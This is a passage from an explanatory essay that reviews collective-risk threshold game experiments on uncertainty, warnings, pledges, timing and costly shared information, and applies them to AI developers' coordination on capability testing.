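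In the 2025 experiment, the narrow range ran from $108 to $132, which is 10 percent either side of $120. The range that worked in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, and the more precise warning in 2026, ran from 145 to 155, only about 3 percent either side of 150. Groups did badly in both experiments when the range was 135 to 165, which is 10 percent either side of 150. With that range, none of the ten groups in 2014 was certain to avoid catastrophe, and only 28 percent of groups in 2026 reached 150 tokens.

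Each of the three narrow ranges is a tenth as wide as the widest range that players faced in the same experiment ($24 compared with $240, and 10 chips or tokens compared with 100). This is apparently why *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes 145 to 155 as "10% uncertainty" and 100 to 200 as "100% uncertainty". But a tenth of the starting range is a poor target too, because a group that started with a very wide range could meet it and still know very little.

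In theory the limit depends on payoffs, as the dividing line did in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. Players in Hurlstone and colleagues' games lose 90 percent of what they have left if the group fails. Let k be the amount each player has left after everyone has paid an equal share of complete safety, and let W be the width of the range. The last unit needed for safety lowers the risk by 1/W, which is worth 0.9k/W to the player who pays it. Since the group is then safe, the player could otherwise have kept nearly the full value of that unit. Paying for complete safety is therefore in a player's interest only if

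W ≤ 0.9k

For a threshold centred on 100 tokens, this gives a maximum width of about 16.5 tokens, or 8 percent either side. For one centred on 150, players have about half as much left to protect, and the maximum falls to about 8.3 tokens, or less than 3 percent either side. The same players with the same stakes would need much more precise information only because safety cost more. In the 2025 game the maximum is about $16.70. The most precise warnings in the two experiments were $24 and 10 tokens wide, so both were slightly too vague for self-interested players to pay for complete safety. This fits the groups' tendency to stop partway through the range.

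People can tolerate much more uncertainty when the stakes are high enough. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025), in *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, ran a game with 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines in which disaster could strike repeatedly. Groups of four played twenty rounds, and in each round every player received 20 units to divide between a shared pot and a private account. In one version, each round had a 40 percent chance of a check, and if a check happened, a group that had contributed fewer than 60 units in that round lost everything it had earned so far. In another version, the required amount could be anything from 50 to 70 units, and players learned it only after contributing.

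This range extends about 17 percent either side of 60, yet contributions were significantly higher than when players knew the requirement was 60. Over time they rose towards 70, enough to be safe whatever the requirement was. The higher contributions make sense given the payoffs. A player who puts a unit into the pot gets 0.4 units back, so the net cost is 0.6. Within the uncertain range, each unit also lowers the chance of losing everything in that round by about two percentage points. For a player who has already earned 100 units, that protection is worth about two units, more than three times the cost. Players could also learn from losses and carry on, which an AI catastrophe might not allow.

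A percentage target has a further problem when applied to AI, because the percentage depends on which quantity is used. In the earlier example, K lay between 60 and 80, or 14 percent either side of the middle, which put R between 20 and 40, or 33 percent either side. Neither percentage is more correct. An estimate of the precision AI tests need would have to start from what developers stand to lose and what safeguards and delay would cost them.

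### Pledges made after the warning

In both experiments, players made a new proposal and a new pledge before round 6, after any warning had appeared. The new pledges were a much better guide to what groups eventually gave than the first pledges or either set of proposals. In the 2025 experiment, according to the supplement to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, each extra dollar a group pledged before round 6 went with about 93 cents more in total contributions. The first pledges and both sets of proposals had no reliable link with contributions once the analysis took the later pledges into account. This analysis combined all forty groups, including those that received no warning.

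The 2026 experiment gave a similar result with 150 groups. Second pledges and second proposals both predicted contributions, and the first ones did not. Hurlstone and colleagues note one exception: in the condition with the most precise warning, second pledges did not predict which groups would give more. Pledges and contributions there were so closely clustered that there was little variation to predict.

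This result is partly arithmetic. A pledge covered all ten rounds, and by round 6 the players had already made half their contributions and could see everyone else's. Someone who has given $12 and pledges $20 is predicting only the remaining $8. This would make later pledges more accurate even if nobody took them seriously as promises.

Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that countries should have to submit new climate pledges when an early warning arrives. Their experiments can't show whether this would increase contributions, because every group renewed its pledges. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes better evidence from a 2011 experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues. Six players faced a known threshold, and for the first three rounds the software made three of them contribute the maximum and the other three contribute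 nothing. Once players were free to choose, the three who had kept their money still gave much less than the others. When players could make pledges before rounds 4 and 7, groups were much more likely to avoid the loss, because the richer players could offer to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. Pledges made partway through can therefore help a group avoid the loss, at least when everyone knows the threshold.

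A promise that an AI developer has renewed in light of the latest test results probably predicts its behavior better than an older promise does. A developer that declines to renew its promise also gives its rivals useful information.

### False alarms and late signals

Every warning in these experiments was true and came from the people who ran the game. Warnings about real systems are less dependable. Many methods for detecting climate tipping points rely on signs that a system is recovering more slowly from disturbances, which may mean it is close to a sudden change. *Time Irreversibility as an Indicator of Approaching Tipping Points in Earth Subsystems* (2026) notes that these methods are prone to false alarms, because changes in background noise can look like the same slowdown. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) also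 discusses other explanations for such signals.

The payoffs in the 2025 game allow a rough estimate of how doubt about the warning would affect cooperation. Suppose players think there is an 80 percent chance that the narrow warning is right, and that otherwise the threshold could still be anywhere from $0 to $240. Self-interested players could then settle on a total of about $122, only $3 less than if they trusted the warning completely. If they think the warning is as likely to be wrong as right, cooperation fails. The most promising total would be about $114, or $19 each, but a player who gives $19 can expect to finish with about $9, while one who gives nothing when the other five pay can expect about $11. Cooperation starts to fail when confidence in the warning drops a little below 60 percent. An imperfect test of AI models may therefore still support cooperation, but only if the parties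 believe it is more likely right than wrong.

A false alarm also wastes the contributions of those who respond to it, and they may be slower to respond to the next one. Neither experiment included a second warning, so neither shows how quickly people lose trust in warnings. Missed signals are a separate danger, because a group that relies on a warning may cross the threshold while believing it is still far away.

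Even an accurate warning may come too late to be useful. The surest way to find out where a threshold lies is to get close to it, so the most precise information tends to come when there is least time to act. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that by then countries may have few immediate options besides adapting to the damage or trying to engineer the climate directly. Hurlstone and colleagues always gave their warnings at the halfway point, so it isn't known how much less effective they would have been in round 8.

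The warnings also came as a surprise, so players had no reason to hold back while waiting for one. AI developers, however, know that researchers are working on better tests. They might use the time to prepare, or they might put off costly measures in the hope that the tests will show they are unnecessary. The experimenters recognise that advance notice could have either effect, and they leave the question to future experiments.

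## Why players act late

People who expect better information may put off acting until it arrives. Players in threshold games delay even when they have nothing to wait for. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) notes that players facing a high risk in Milinski and colleagues' 2008 game tended to leave their contributions until the second half. This is procrastination, because contributions in earlier rounds would have counted equally.

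Players who give little may be waiting to see whether others contribute before they risk their money. They may have fallen behind and still intend to catch up as the deadline nears, or they may have decided the target is out of reach and given up. Contributions rise towards the end of a game when players are waiting or catching up and fall when they have given up, so round-by-round records help to distinguish giving up from the other two.

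### How people spread their contributions

The 2008 players had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing their remaining money if their group missed its €120 target. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) report in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* that half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one in ten when it was 50 percent and none when it was 10 percent. Many groups fell just short, which Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) call the worst possible outcome in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. At the 90 percent risk, a player who gave €18 to such a group had a one-in-ten chance of keeping the remaining €22, worth €2.20 on average. A player who gave nothing had the same chance of keeping €40, worth €4 on average.

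The delay was slight when Fernández Domingos and colleagues repeated the game. Groups gave about 12 units a round on average, the pace they needed. Contributions dipped a little after round 5 and did not recover until round 10. Only 11 of the 72 players gave 2 units in every round, so most players who gave a fair share in total gave unevenly.

In *Cooperative interaction of rich and poor can be catalyzed by intermediate climate targets*, Milinski, Röhl and Marotzke (2011) added a target that groups had to meet by the middle of the game. Missing it put the players' money at risk early, as the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* explains. Groups without this target gave fairly steadily. Groups with it gave more and more until the middle of the game, then much less, and then more again, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention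 of dangerous climate change*. They were only modestly more likely to reach the final target, so the extra deadline affected the timing of contributions more than the chance of success.

The early threat seems to have worked best on players with a lot to lose. When losses could begin midway through the game, rich players in groups with poor members gave much more than players in all-rich groups. The risk was only 10 percent, and Milinski said in *Ein Ass im Klima-Poker* (MaxPlanckForschung) that he had expected hardly anyone to take it seriously.

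The results of the 2025 warning experiment don't look like simple procrastination. Groups that knew the threshold gave at a fairly constant rate, apart from a dip in round 7. In groups whose uncertainty never narrowed, contributions declined, and the decline steepened after players renewed their pledges in round 6. Contributions did not differ significantly between any of the conditions over the first five rounds, so players facing an uncertain threshold started about as generously as the others and gave less later. Some may have given up, while others may have felt that they had already contributed enough to be safe.

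### Why waiting can pay

It isn't obvious what a player gains by waiting, so Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated a population of players who follow fixed rules. For each round, a rule sets one amount to give if the common account has reached a certain level and another amount if it hasn't. The players meet in random groups of six and play many games. Rules that earn more spread to more players in the next generation, and a few rules change at random.

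When the risk of loss is high, the simulated players come to give nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in every round of the second half. In the 2008 game, that would mean giving nothing for five rounds and then €4 in each of the last five. Each player still pays a fair share of €20, but the delay protects them against free riders. If the account is empty after five rounds, the group can reach €120 only if all six players give €4 in every remaining round, so anyone who skips a payment ruins the result for everyone, including themselves.

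Early contributions remove that pressure. Suppose three players each give €4 in round 1 and the group otherwise follows the late schedule. The group then has €12 to spare, so another player can skip three payments, giving €8 instead of €20, and still share in the success. Giving late avoids this problem. Hilbe and colleagues describe delay as a form of self-commitment, because players who have waited can no longer make up for what others fail to give.

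The simulated players wait as long as the limit on each payment allows. In a ten-round game with a fair share of 10 units, they give one unit every round if the maximum is one, but wait until the ninth round if it is five. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen added enough interest to the common account that a small early payment could replace a larger late one, contributions moved to the first half of the game. Cooperation also became less stable because other strategies could invade more easily.

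Hilbe and colleagues show the danger of going first in a game with two players and two rounds. Each player can pay half their money in either round, and the pair needs two such payments to succeed. A wait-and-see player pays nothing in the first round, then pays in the second only if the other player hasn't paid yet. Two wait-and-see players both pay in the second round and succeed. But if a wait-and-see player meets someone who pays in the first round and then stops, the pair makes only one payment and fails. When failure meant certain loss, the simulated players were twice as likely to pay in the second round as in the first.

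Early givers still help cooperation start, because some players contribute only after seeing that others have. For this reason, simulated populations were more likely to learn to cooperate with two rounds than with one, especially at intermediate levels of risk. Once cooperation is common, strategies of giving late become more common, since late givers are harder to exploit. A population may therefore need early givers to begin cooperating but have few of them later.

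Hilbe and colleagues found considerably more procrastination in their simulations than among the students in the 2008 experiment. The students played only once and had no chance to learn that waiting was to their advantage. They may also have felt they ought to give a fair amount each round. The researchers predict that experienced players would wait longer.

### When it is better to act at once

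In these models, the loss can come only at the end, so a player who waits is safe in the meantime. Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (2018). In their simulations, losses could occur in every round, only in the first, only in the last, or in one round picked at random. They also varied how much of a player's wealth a loss destroyed and how quickly contributions reduced the risk.

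Suppose each player has 40 units and the group can remove all risk if everyone pays 20. Until they do, every round carries a 50 percent chance that everyone loses everything. If the players pay in the first round, each keeps 20 for certain. If they wait until the second, there is a 50 percent chance that they have already lost everything, so each keeps 10 on average. If the loss could come only after the second round, each player would keep 20 either way.

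Waiting was the best strategy only if the loss came at a known time and the risk fell sharply once contributions passed a threshold. Otherwise, players did better by giving a substantial amount in the first round. This held even when a loss took only part of their wealth, as long as contributions could reduce the risk. Most of the simulations used pairs of players, but Abou Chakra and colleagues report similar effects in larger groups.

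Players may act late more because they know the end date than because the threshold is sharp. In the 2012 simulations, players still contributed late when the risk fell smoothly, provided it was high enough and the loss could come only at the end. AI developers don't know when the last round will be. Under these models, even a selfish developer has reason to act early if its own restraint can lower the risk.

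Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that people do give earlier when they don't know which round will be the last. All groups had the same target and knew the game would last ten rounds on average. For 12 groups, it lasted exactly ten. For 14 others, it had a one-in-three chance of ending after each round from round 8 on. For the remaining 15, the chance was one in five after each round from round 6 on.

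Successful groups with a fixed ending reached the target only in the last round. In both conditions with an uncertain ending, successful groups reached it by round 8 on average. But giving earlier did not make success more likely. Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that 8 of the 12 groups with a fixed ending succeeded, compared with 9 of 14 with moderate uncertainty and 7 of 15 with high uncertainty. These differences could easily be due to chance.

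A group that kept to 12 units a round needed ten rounds to raise 120 units. Its chance of getting that many rounds was about 44 percent with moderate uncertainty and 41 percent with high uncertainty. To be certain of success in the most uncertain condition, a group had to raise the 120 units in six rounds. That took 20 units a round from six players who could give at most 24 between them, and on average groups gave less than this.

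When players didn't know when the game would end, those in successful groups gave more after the others had given more. This pattern was absent when the ending was fixed. They also shared the burden less equally. In successful groups, 21 of 48 players gave exactly their fair share with a fixed ending, compared with 8 of 42 in the most uncertain condition.

Uncertainty about the deadline thus led players to contribute earlier, whereas in the 2025 experiment, contributions declined over time when the amount was uncertain. This makes sense because only an uncertain deadline adds a penalty for waiting. None of these experiments combined the two kinds of uncertainty, although AI developers face both.

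### Falling behind and giving up

Tavoni and colleagues tested what happens when some players begin with a lead. They put 240 students in 40 groups and forced their payments in the first three rounds. In half the groups, three "poor" players paid €4 a round and three "rich" players paid nothing. In the other half, every player paid €2 a round. Every group therefore entered round 4 with €36, exactly on course for the €120 target. Half the groups could make pledges. A group that missed the target faced a 50 percent chance of losing everything.

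| Start of the game | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With so few groups, even the rise from two successes to six might be due to chance. The evidence that early behaviour predicts success is stronger. In round 4, the first in which players could choose, members of groups that later succeeded gave €1.92 on average, compared with €1.25 in groups that failed. For a whole group the gap was only about €4, which a single extra payment could have closed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the first contributions matter mainly as a signal of commitment. Some groups may also have had more generous members, who gave more in round 4 and in every later round.

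The payoffs help explain why a weak start could be so damaging. A player in an equal group had €34 left at round 4. If everyone paid a fair share of the remaining €84, each would finish with €20. If no one gave any more, each could expect €17 from the gamble. If one player drops out, the other five must pay an average of €16.80 each, leaving them €17.20, hardly more than the gamble is worth. If two drop out, the remaining four must pay €21 each and would keep only €13. A selfish player who suspects that two others have stopped would therefore do better to stop as well. With the 90 percent risk of the original game, the gamble would be worth only €3.40, and the remaining four would still do better to keep contributing.

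Many equal groups did give up early. Of the eight that failed, six contributed no more than €70 in total, including the €36 from the fixed rounds. Among the twelve unequal groups that failed, only two stopped so soon. Many of the others were clearly still trying to reach the target in the last rounds, so their members contributed more money and then faced the same gamble with what was left.

Once players in the failing groups could choose how much to give, the rich gave about twice as much as the poor, though not enough to cancel their initial advantage. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises the experiment as one in which the rich went on giving much less than the poor. That is true of the failing groups' totals over the whole game, which were €12.83 for each rich player and €18.17 for each poor one, but €12 of each poor player's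 total came from the fixed rounds. In successful groups, both kinds of player gave about €20 in total. Most of the rich players in failing groups were willing to reduce the inequality but not to remove it, and the poor were unwilling to make up the difference.

Pledges seem to have helped groups catch up. In equal groups that could make pledges, €4 payments were 71 percent more common in rounds 8 to 10 than in rounds 5 to 7. In unequal groups without pledges, €4 payments became 21 percent less common over the same period, and players gave nothing 32 percent more often. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar benefit from a different experiment. Communication helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but it had no effect on committed free riders.

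### The arithmetic of catching up

Whether a group can still catch up depends on how fast its members can contribute. Suppose that N players can each give at most m per round and that they have given C so far. To reach a threshold Q, they need at least

(Q − C)/(N × m)

more rounds. Six players who can each give €4 raise at most €24 a round, so in the 2008 game they need five rounds to collect €120 from nothing. The latest they can start is round 6, which is when the simulated players in Abou Chakra and Traulsen's model begin to pay.

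Groups had much more room to catch up after half time in the 2025 warning experiment than in the 2026 one. In the 2025 game, six players could add $120 in the last five rounds. A group that had given nothing by half time could still reach $120, and one with $12 could reach $132, the top of the narrow range. In the 2026 game, groups could add only 100 tokens after half time, so a group with fewer than 50 could not reach a threshold of 150 announced then. A group heading steadily for 100, the middle of the original range, would have exactly 50 and could reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round. To be certain of safety, it would have needed 55 tokens at half time with the more precise warning and 65 with the less precise one.

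An uncertain threshold shortens the time a group can wait, because a group that wants to be sure of safety has to plan for the top of the range. Players who know only that the threshold lies between 50 and 150 tokens need eight rounds of maximum payments to reach 150, so they can wait two rounds at most. In the 2025 game, the top of the starting range equaled all the players' money, so if anyone skipped a payment in round 1, the group could no longer be sure of safety unless a warning later lowered the top of the range.

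The formula also assumes that everyone contributes. If some players won't, N is the number who will. In the 2008 game, a group with €60 at half time can finish in three rounds if all six members give the maximum. If only three do, it needs all five remaining rounds but can still succeed. Those three players would pay €30 each over the whole game and keep €10, which is better than a one-in-ten chance of keeping €30. A group with nothing at half time fails if even one member misses a payment. The slack that early contributions create can attract free riders, as the evolutionary models predict, but it also protects the group against mistakes and dropouts.

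Players can judge how long to wait only if they know m, the most they can contribute. Abou Chakra and Traulsen warn that people who don't know this limit may be too optimistic about making up for lost time. In the laboratory, the rules state the limit, but for AI developers it depends on how quickly they can slow down or get new safeguards working, and they may not find that out until they try.

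## Who pays for information about the threshold, and what sharing it changes

In the experiments described so far, the people running the game provided any information about the threshold for free. Outside the laboratory, someone has to pay for it. Designing a test for dangerous abilities takes skilled people and time, and once one developer learns something useful, others may be able to use it without paying. Knowledge of the threshold can therefore be a public good in its own right, and groups may have too little of it because everyone hopes someone else will pay.

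### What knowing the threshold is worth to a buyer

Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, simulated 100 players who meet in random groups of eight for a single round. In rescaled units, each player starts with 100 and contributes either 10 or nothing. The threshold is the number of contributors the group needs, from zero to eight. If too few people contribute, each player loses 100 units with a set probability. Before choosing, a player can pay to see the exact threshold, for 1 unit in one version and 10 in another.

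A contribution changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contributor short. If the chance of that is P and the risk of loss is r, contributing gains a player

100 × r × P − 10

units on average. P depends on the threshold. A player who has seen the threshold can contribute only when the gain is positive, while one who hasn't must make the same choice whatever the threshold is.

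Suppose, for example, that all nine thresholds are equally likely, the risk of loss is 90 percent, and each of the seven other players contributes with probability one half.

| Contributors needed | Chance that one contribution decides the outcome | Average gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −10.0 |
| 1 or 8 | 0.8% | −9.3 |
| 2 or 7 | 5.5% | −5.1 |
| 3 or 6 | 16.4% | +4.8 |
| 4 or 5 | 27.3% | +14.6 |

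Someone who contributes without learning the threshold breaks even on average across the nine thresholds. Someone who learns it first contributes only when the group needs three to six contributors, and gains about 4.3 units on average, so the information is well worth buying for 1 unit but not for 10.

Information about the threshold can never be worth more to a player than the 10 units that a contribution costs. Players who would otherwise contribute benefit only by learning when they can save those 10 units. Players who would otherwise give nothing would lose money on average, or at best break even, if they contributed without this information. Their gain from contributing at thresholds where it pays off is therefore no more than their loss from contributing at the others, which is at most 10 units.

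Successful rules spread and players occasionally try others at random, as in Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations. Players who buy information contribute either only when the group needs at least four contributors or only when it needs fewer than four. When information cost 1 unit, roughly 30 to 50 percent of players bought it, and groups succeeded more often at nearly every level of risk. When it cost 10 units, few bought it, and groups did worse than when no information was for sale. Real players could ignore overpriced information, so this harm may depend on the simulated players trying rules at random.

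Testing an AI model probably costs much less than delaying it for months, so testing would fall in the cheap range. But a buyer in the simulations sees the exact threshold, while testing gives an AI developer only a better idea of what its own model can do and perhaps a slightly narrower range for where danger begins.

The simulated buyers also made poor use of what they learned. In the example above, a player who contributes whenever the group needs at least four contributors gets only about half the value of the information. This player contributes when the group needs seven or eight, where one contribution rarely matters, but not when it needs three. In the simulated populations, buyers did worse than if they had made the best fixed choice, even before subtracting what they paid for the information.

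Their groups still benefited. When several players act on the same information, their combined contributions can decide the outcome even if no single one does. As many as 48 to 96 percent of successful groups, depending on which thresholds were most likely, would have failed without the members who acted on information. A developer that considers only its own return may therefore test less than would be best for everyone.

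### When one purchase serves the whole group

Fernández Domingos and colleagues then let a single purchase inform the whole group. Buyers contribute if the group needs at least four contributors. Information free-riders follow the same rule if somebody else has bought the information, and otherwise give nothing. With sharing, cooperation emerged at a lower risk of loss, because one buyer could coordinate everyone willing to act on the information. The improvement was largest when high thresholds were most likely. It shrank at high risk, where groups usually succeeded anyway.

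A second purchase adds nothing to what the group knows, so players have a reason to leave buying to others. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants the job done but would prefer that someone else did it. Buyers earned less than the free-riders who used their information when the risk was too low for cooperation to develop, but they earned more when the risk was higher. Free-riders in a group without a buyer learn nothing and contribute nothing, and their group is more likely to fail.

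The researchers also placed the players on a network, where each could pass on what they had heard to seven neighbours. Groups succeeded somewhat more often, but fewer players paid for information. The population then depends on a few buyers, which matters most when some of the information being shared is false.

### Errors and lies

When players made small, honest mistakes each time they passed on the threshold, groups succeeded about as often as before, because some errors were too high and others too low.

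False information was much more harmful. The researchers added players who never contributed and always reported that the group needed no contributions. With all thresholds equally likely, five such players among the 100 lowered the success rate by 14 to 16 percentage points. In networks where a few players had many more connections than the rest, false information from these hubs did 1.5 to 3 times as much damage as it did from random positions. When high thresholds were likely, five such players at the hubs cut the success rate from 27 percent to 2 percent.

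Some of this damage came from the liars' failure to contribute. In the largest attack, twenty liars reduced the success rate from 81 percent to 12 percent, but twenty silent players who never contributed reduced it to 41 percent. More than half the fall would have happened without any lies. The success rate eventually recovered after the researchers removed the liars, but this took much longer after the largest attack.

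Buyers limited the spread of false information because they knew the true threshold and passed it on. False information reached 35 percent of the population when fewer than 5 percent of players were buyers, but only 6 percent when more than 15 percent were. Having several AI developers or institutes run similar tests therefore offers protection if a widely trusted source wrongly reports that no danger is near, though the duplication may seem wasteful. The simulations probably exaggerate the harm from lies, because the players never learn to distrust a source that has misled them. They also cover only false reassurance, not false alarms.

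### Private and visible purchases

People don't follow fixed rules, and they can draw conclusions when someone else buys information. Stangenberg and Xu (2025), in *You Know, So I Know!*, tested this with students in Groningen, who played twelve rounds in randomly matched pairs. Each player had 10 units and could give 0, 5 or 10. The threshold was equally likely to be 10 or 20. If the pair's contributions reached it, each player received 15 units. Players never got their contributions back.

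Players could pay ten euro cents for a signal about the threshold that was right 90 percent of the time. The signal always stayed private. In one version, players never learned whether their partner had bought one, while in another they found out before deciding how much to give.

| Version | Pairs that reached the threshold | Pairs in which both players bought a signal | Success rate when both bought |
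|---|---|---|---|
| No signals for sale | 27% | none | none |
| Private purchases | 39% | 40% | 54% |
| Visible purchases | 50% | 54% | 69% |

The chance to buy a signal raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, and making purchases visible added another 11. Two informed players do best if both give 5 after a low signal and 10 after a high one, in which case they succeed about 90 percent of the time. But giving 10 is risky, because it is wasted if the threshold is 20 and the partner gives less. When purchases were private, only 35 percent of buyers chose this plan, while 51 percent planned to give 5 after a low signal and nothing after a high one. When players could see that they had both bought a signal, 68 percent chose the plan of giving 5 or 10.

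Individual players were not significantly more likely to buy when purchases were visible, but both players bought in more of the pairs. Based on the figures in the table and Stangenberg and Xu's success rates for other pairs, this increase in pairs where both bought accounts for less than four of the 11 points. Most of the improvement came from what players did once they knew about each other's purchases. However, buyers gave about one unit less on average if they saw that their partner had not bought a signal.

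In a further version, the experimenters decided who received signals. Signals that nobody else knew about no longer raised contributions, perhaps because people who choose to buy information are more willing to act on it. Szkup and Trevino found similar self-selection in other coordination games, where players who chose more precise information behaved more predictably afterwards. But when both players knew that both had a signal, 50 percent chose the generous plan, compared with 18 percent when they didn't know whether their partner had one. This version resembles mandatory testing, so it suggests that a legal duty to test AI models would do more for cooperation if developers could confirm that their rivals had complied.

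In about 6 percent of the observations in some sessions, a programming error made the software carry out players' choices as if signals were always right. Stangenberg and Xu recalculated the payoffs and ran extra sessions without the error, and players in those sessions behaved much the same.

Another experiment found that private information can make groups worse off. The thesis *Essays in information acquisition and decision-making* describes an online game in which groups of four could buy private clues about the threshold. Two members of each group expected to lose more from failure than the other two. Groups that could buy clues reached the threshold less often than groups that couldn't, mainly because members who didn't buy clues gave little. The members with less to lose were disproportionately responsible. Larger groups and unequal stakes may explain why the result differs from the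 one in Groningen. AI developers probably resemble these unequal groups more than the Groningen groups, since they disagree about how much they stand to lose.

### Shared findings and shared guesses

If players keep their signals private, each must still guess what the others know. *Crossing the Point of No Return* (Fischbacher, Güth and Levati, 2011) compared private signals with common ones in an experiment with 384 students in Jena. Players in groups of four had 10 points each, and every point contributed gave each member 0.4 points. Each player received a signal between three and eight. The threshold, or "point of no return", was the sum of the group's four signals.

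In some groups, all four players received the same signal and knew this, so they could work out the threshold. In others, each player saw only their own signal. In both cases, the group would reach the threshold exactly if each player gave the amount of their signal.

When missing the threshold cost players 9 percent of their earnings, whether signals were common or private made no difference to success. Contributions declined over time, and by the end almost no groups reached the threshold. Self-interested players would be expected to behave this way, because the penalty was too small to justify contributing. When missing the threshold cost 50 percent of earnings, groups with common signals succeeded more often than groups with private signals.

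Private signals failed partly because players second-guessed them. Many gave more than the signal called for when it was low and less when it was high, as if they wanted everyone to pay a similar amount. Only 7 percent of choices followed the private signal exactly, compared with 20 percent when the signal was common. This comparison mixes the effect of sharing with how much players knew, because common signals revealed the whole threshold and private ones revealed only each player's own part of it. AI developers who keep their findings to themselves may face both problems, since each has only some of the evidence and can't tell what the rest would show.

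Sharing helps less when people have no evidence to share. In *Sharing information and threshold ambiguity in public bads prevention*, Islam, Tanaka and Kotani (2024) had 400 students in Kochi, Japan, play a game in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, players could cooperate or take 60 points for themselves. If the number of players who took the points did not exceed the threshold, everyone in the group received 185 points.

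Some players knew only that the threshold lay between one and three, or between zero and four, and didn't know the odds. In some of these sessions, all players guessed the threshold before each round and then saw everyone's guesses anonymously on a screen. When the threshold lay between one and three, the success rate was 27 percent without shared guesses and 9 percent with them. For the wider range, the rates were 47 and 34 percent.

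The evidence for the narrower range is weaker after adjusting for differences between the players. By chance, the sessions with shared guesses had more players classed as individualistic in an earlier task (52 of 75, compared with 40 of 80). Adjusting for such differences roughly halves the fall in cooperation, from about 10 percentage points to between 5 and 6, a drop that could be due to chance. With the wider range, cooperation was still about 10 points lower after adjustment, but that result is only borderline statistically significant.

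Islam and colleagues didn't test why the guesses did harm. The guesses may have made players more aware of how little anyone knew, or of how much they disagreed. Publishing many opinions about where AI becomes dangerous may likewise be a poor substitute for publishing test results.

People who do have evidence may misreport it. Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, studied groups of three in a game without a threshold, where contributions paid either well or nothing. Each player received a private signal about which was the case, which was right 80 percent of the time, and then sent the others a message saying "high" or "low". Players had an incentive to say "high" whatever their signal, because they gained if others contributed.

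Even so, the players' messages were truthful 98 percent of the time after a high signal and 89 percent after a low one, and the messages improved people's decisions. Cox and Stoddard then changed the game in two ways, each of which nearly doubled the expected gain from lying after a low signal. In both cases players lied more often and communication helped less. An AI developer might be tempted to exaggerate the danger so that rivals slow down, or to play down its own model's results to avoid a delay. It would have far more at stake than the players, who earned $18 on average.

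In an experiment in Rohde's dissertation, most participants who could choose a source of information picked one biased towards reporting low returns from contributing, whatever they had believed beforehand. Contributions fell as a result. This is a reason to be wary of letting AI developers choose who tests their models.

### From small groups to AI developers

The Groningen results suggest that developers could help one another by confirming that they have tested a model, even if the test results must stay secret to protect business interests or avoid helping attackers. Stangenberg and Xu suggest that banks could similarly disclose that they have taken part in a stress test without publishing the results. Confirming only that a test took place would be an inexpensive first step, and easier to agree on than full disclosure.

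Making purchases visible would probably work less well with more than two parties. In a pair, a buyer who sees that the other player has also bought knows that everyone is informed. Players bought signals 71 percent of the time when purchases were visible. If five developers each tested with that probability and decided independently, all five would test only 18 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, any developers that had tested would see that someone hadn't, and might hold back as the Groningen buyers did.

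Seeing a partner buy a signal was also unusually informative in the Groningen experiment. Both signals concerned the same threshold, so if a player received a high signal, there was an 82 percent chance that an informed partner had received one too. AI developers test different models with different methods, so they can infer less about a rival's results from knowing that it ran a test. This strengthens the case for sharing results as well. A developer could also run an easy test and announce that it had tested its model, while players in the experiment couldn't pretend to have bought a signal.

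The case for making results known to everyone rests mainly on the Jena experiment, in which common signals helped only when players stood to lose a lot from failure. Publishing results may therefore do little to persuade a developer that thinks it has little to lose. None of these games let players use what they learned to overtake one another, as AI developers might. The players in Groningen also knew exactly how reliable their signals were, whereas a developer has to judge how far to trust a rival's test result.

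## What a capability test can show about danger

Before developers can act on a test result, they have to work out what it implies about harm. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of a set of virology questions correctly. To conclude that the model is dangerous, developers have to believe that the score reflects a real ability, that this ability would help someone do something they couldn't otherwise do or let an AI agent do it alone, and that this would lead to more attacks or worse ones. More testing can do a lot to show whether the ability is real, rather less to show what people or AI agents could do with it, and very little to show whether attacks would become more frequent or severe.

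### From a score to an ability

Some of the error in a score comes from chance. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that fails a task twelve times in a row might still succeed about one time in five. Repeating the test reduces this error. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool that repeats a test only where the results are not yet precise enough.

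An average score can still mislead, because some uses of a model require one success and others require consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure. Small gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on sixteen correct answers.

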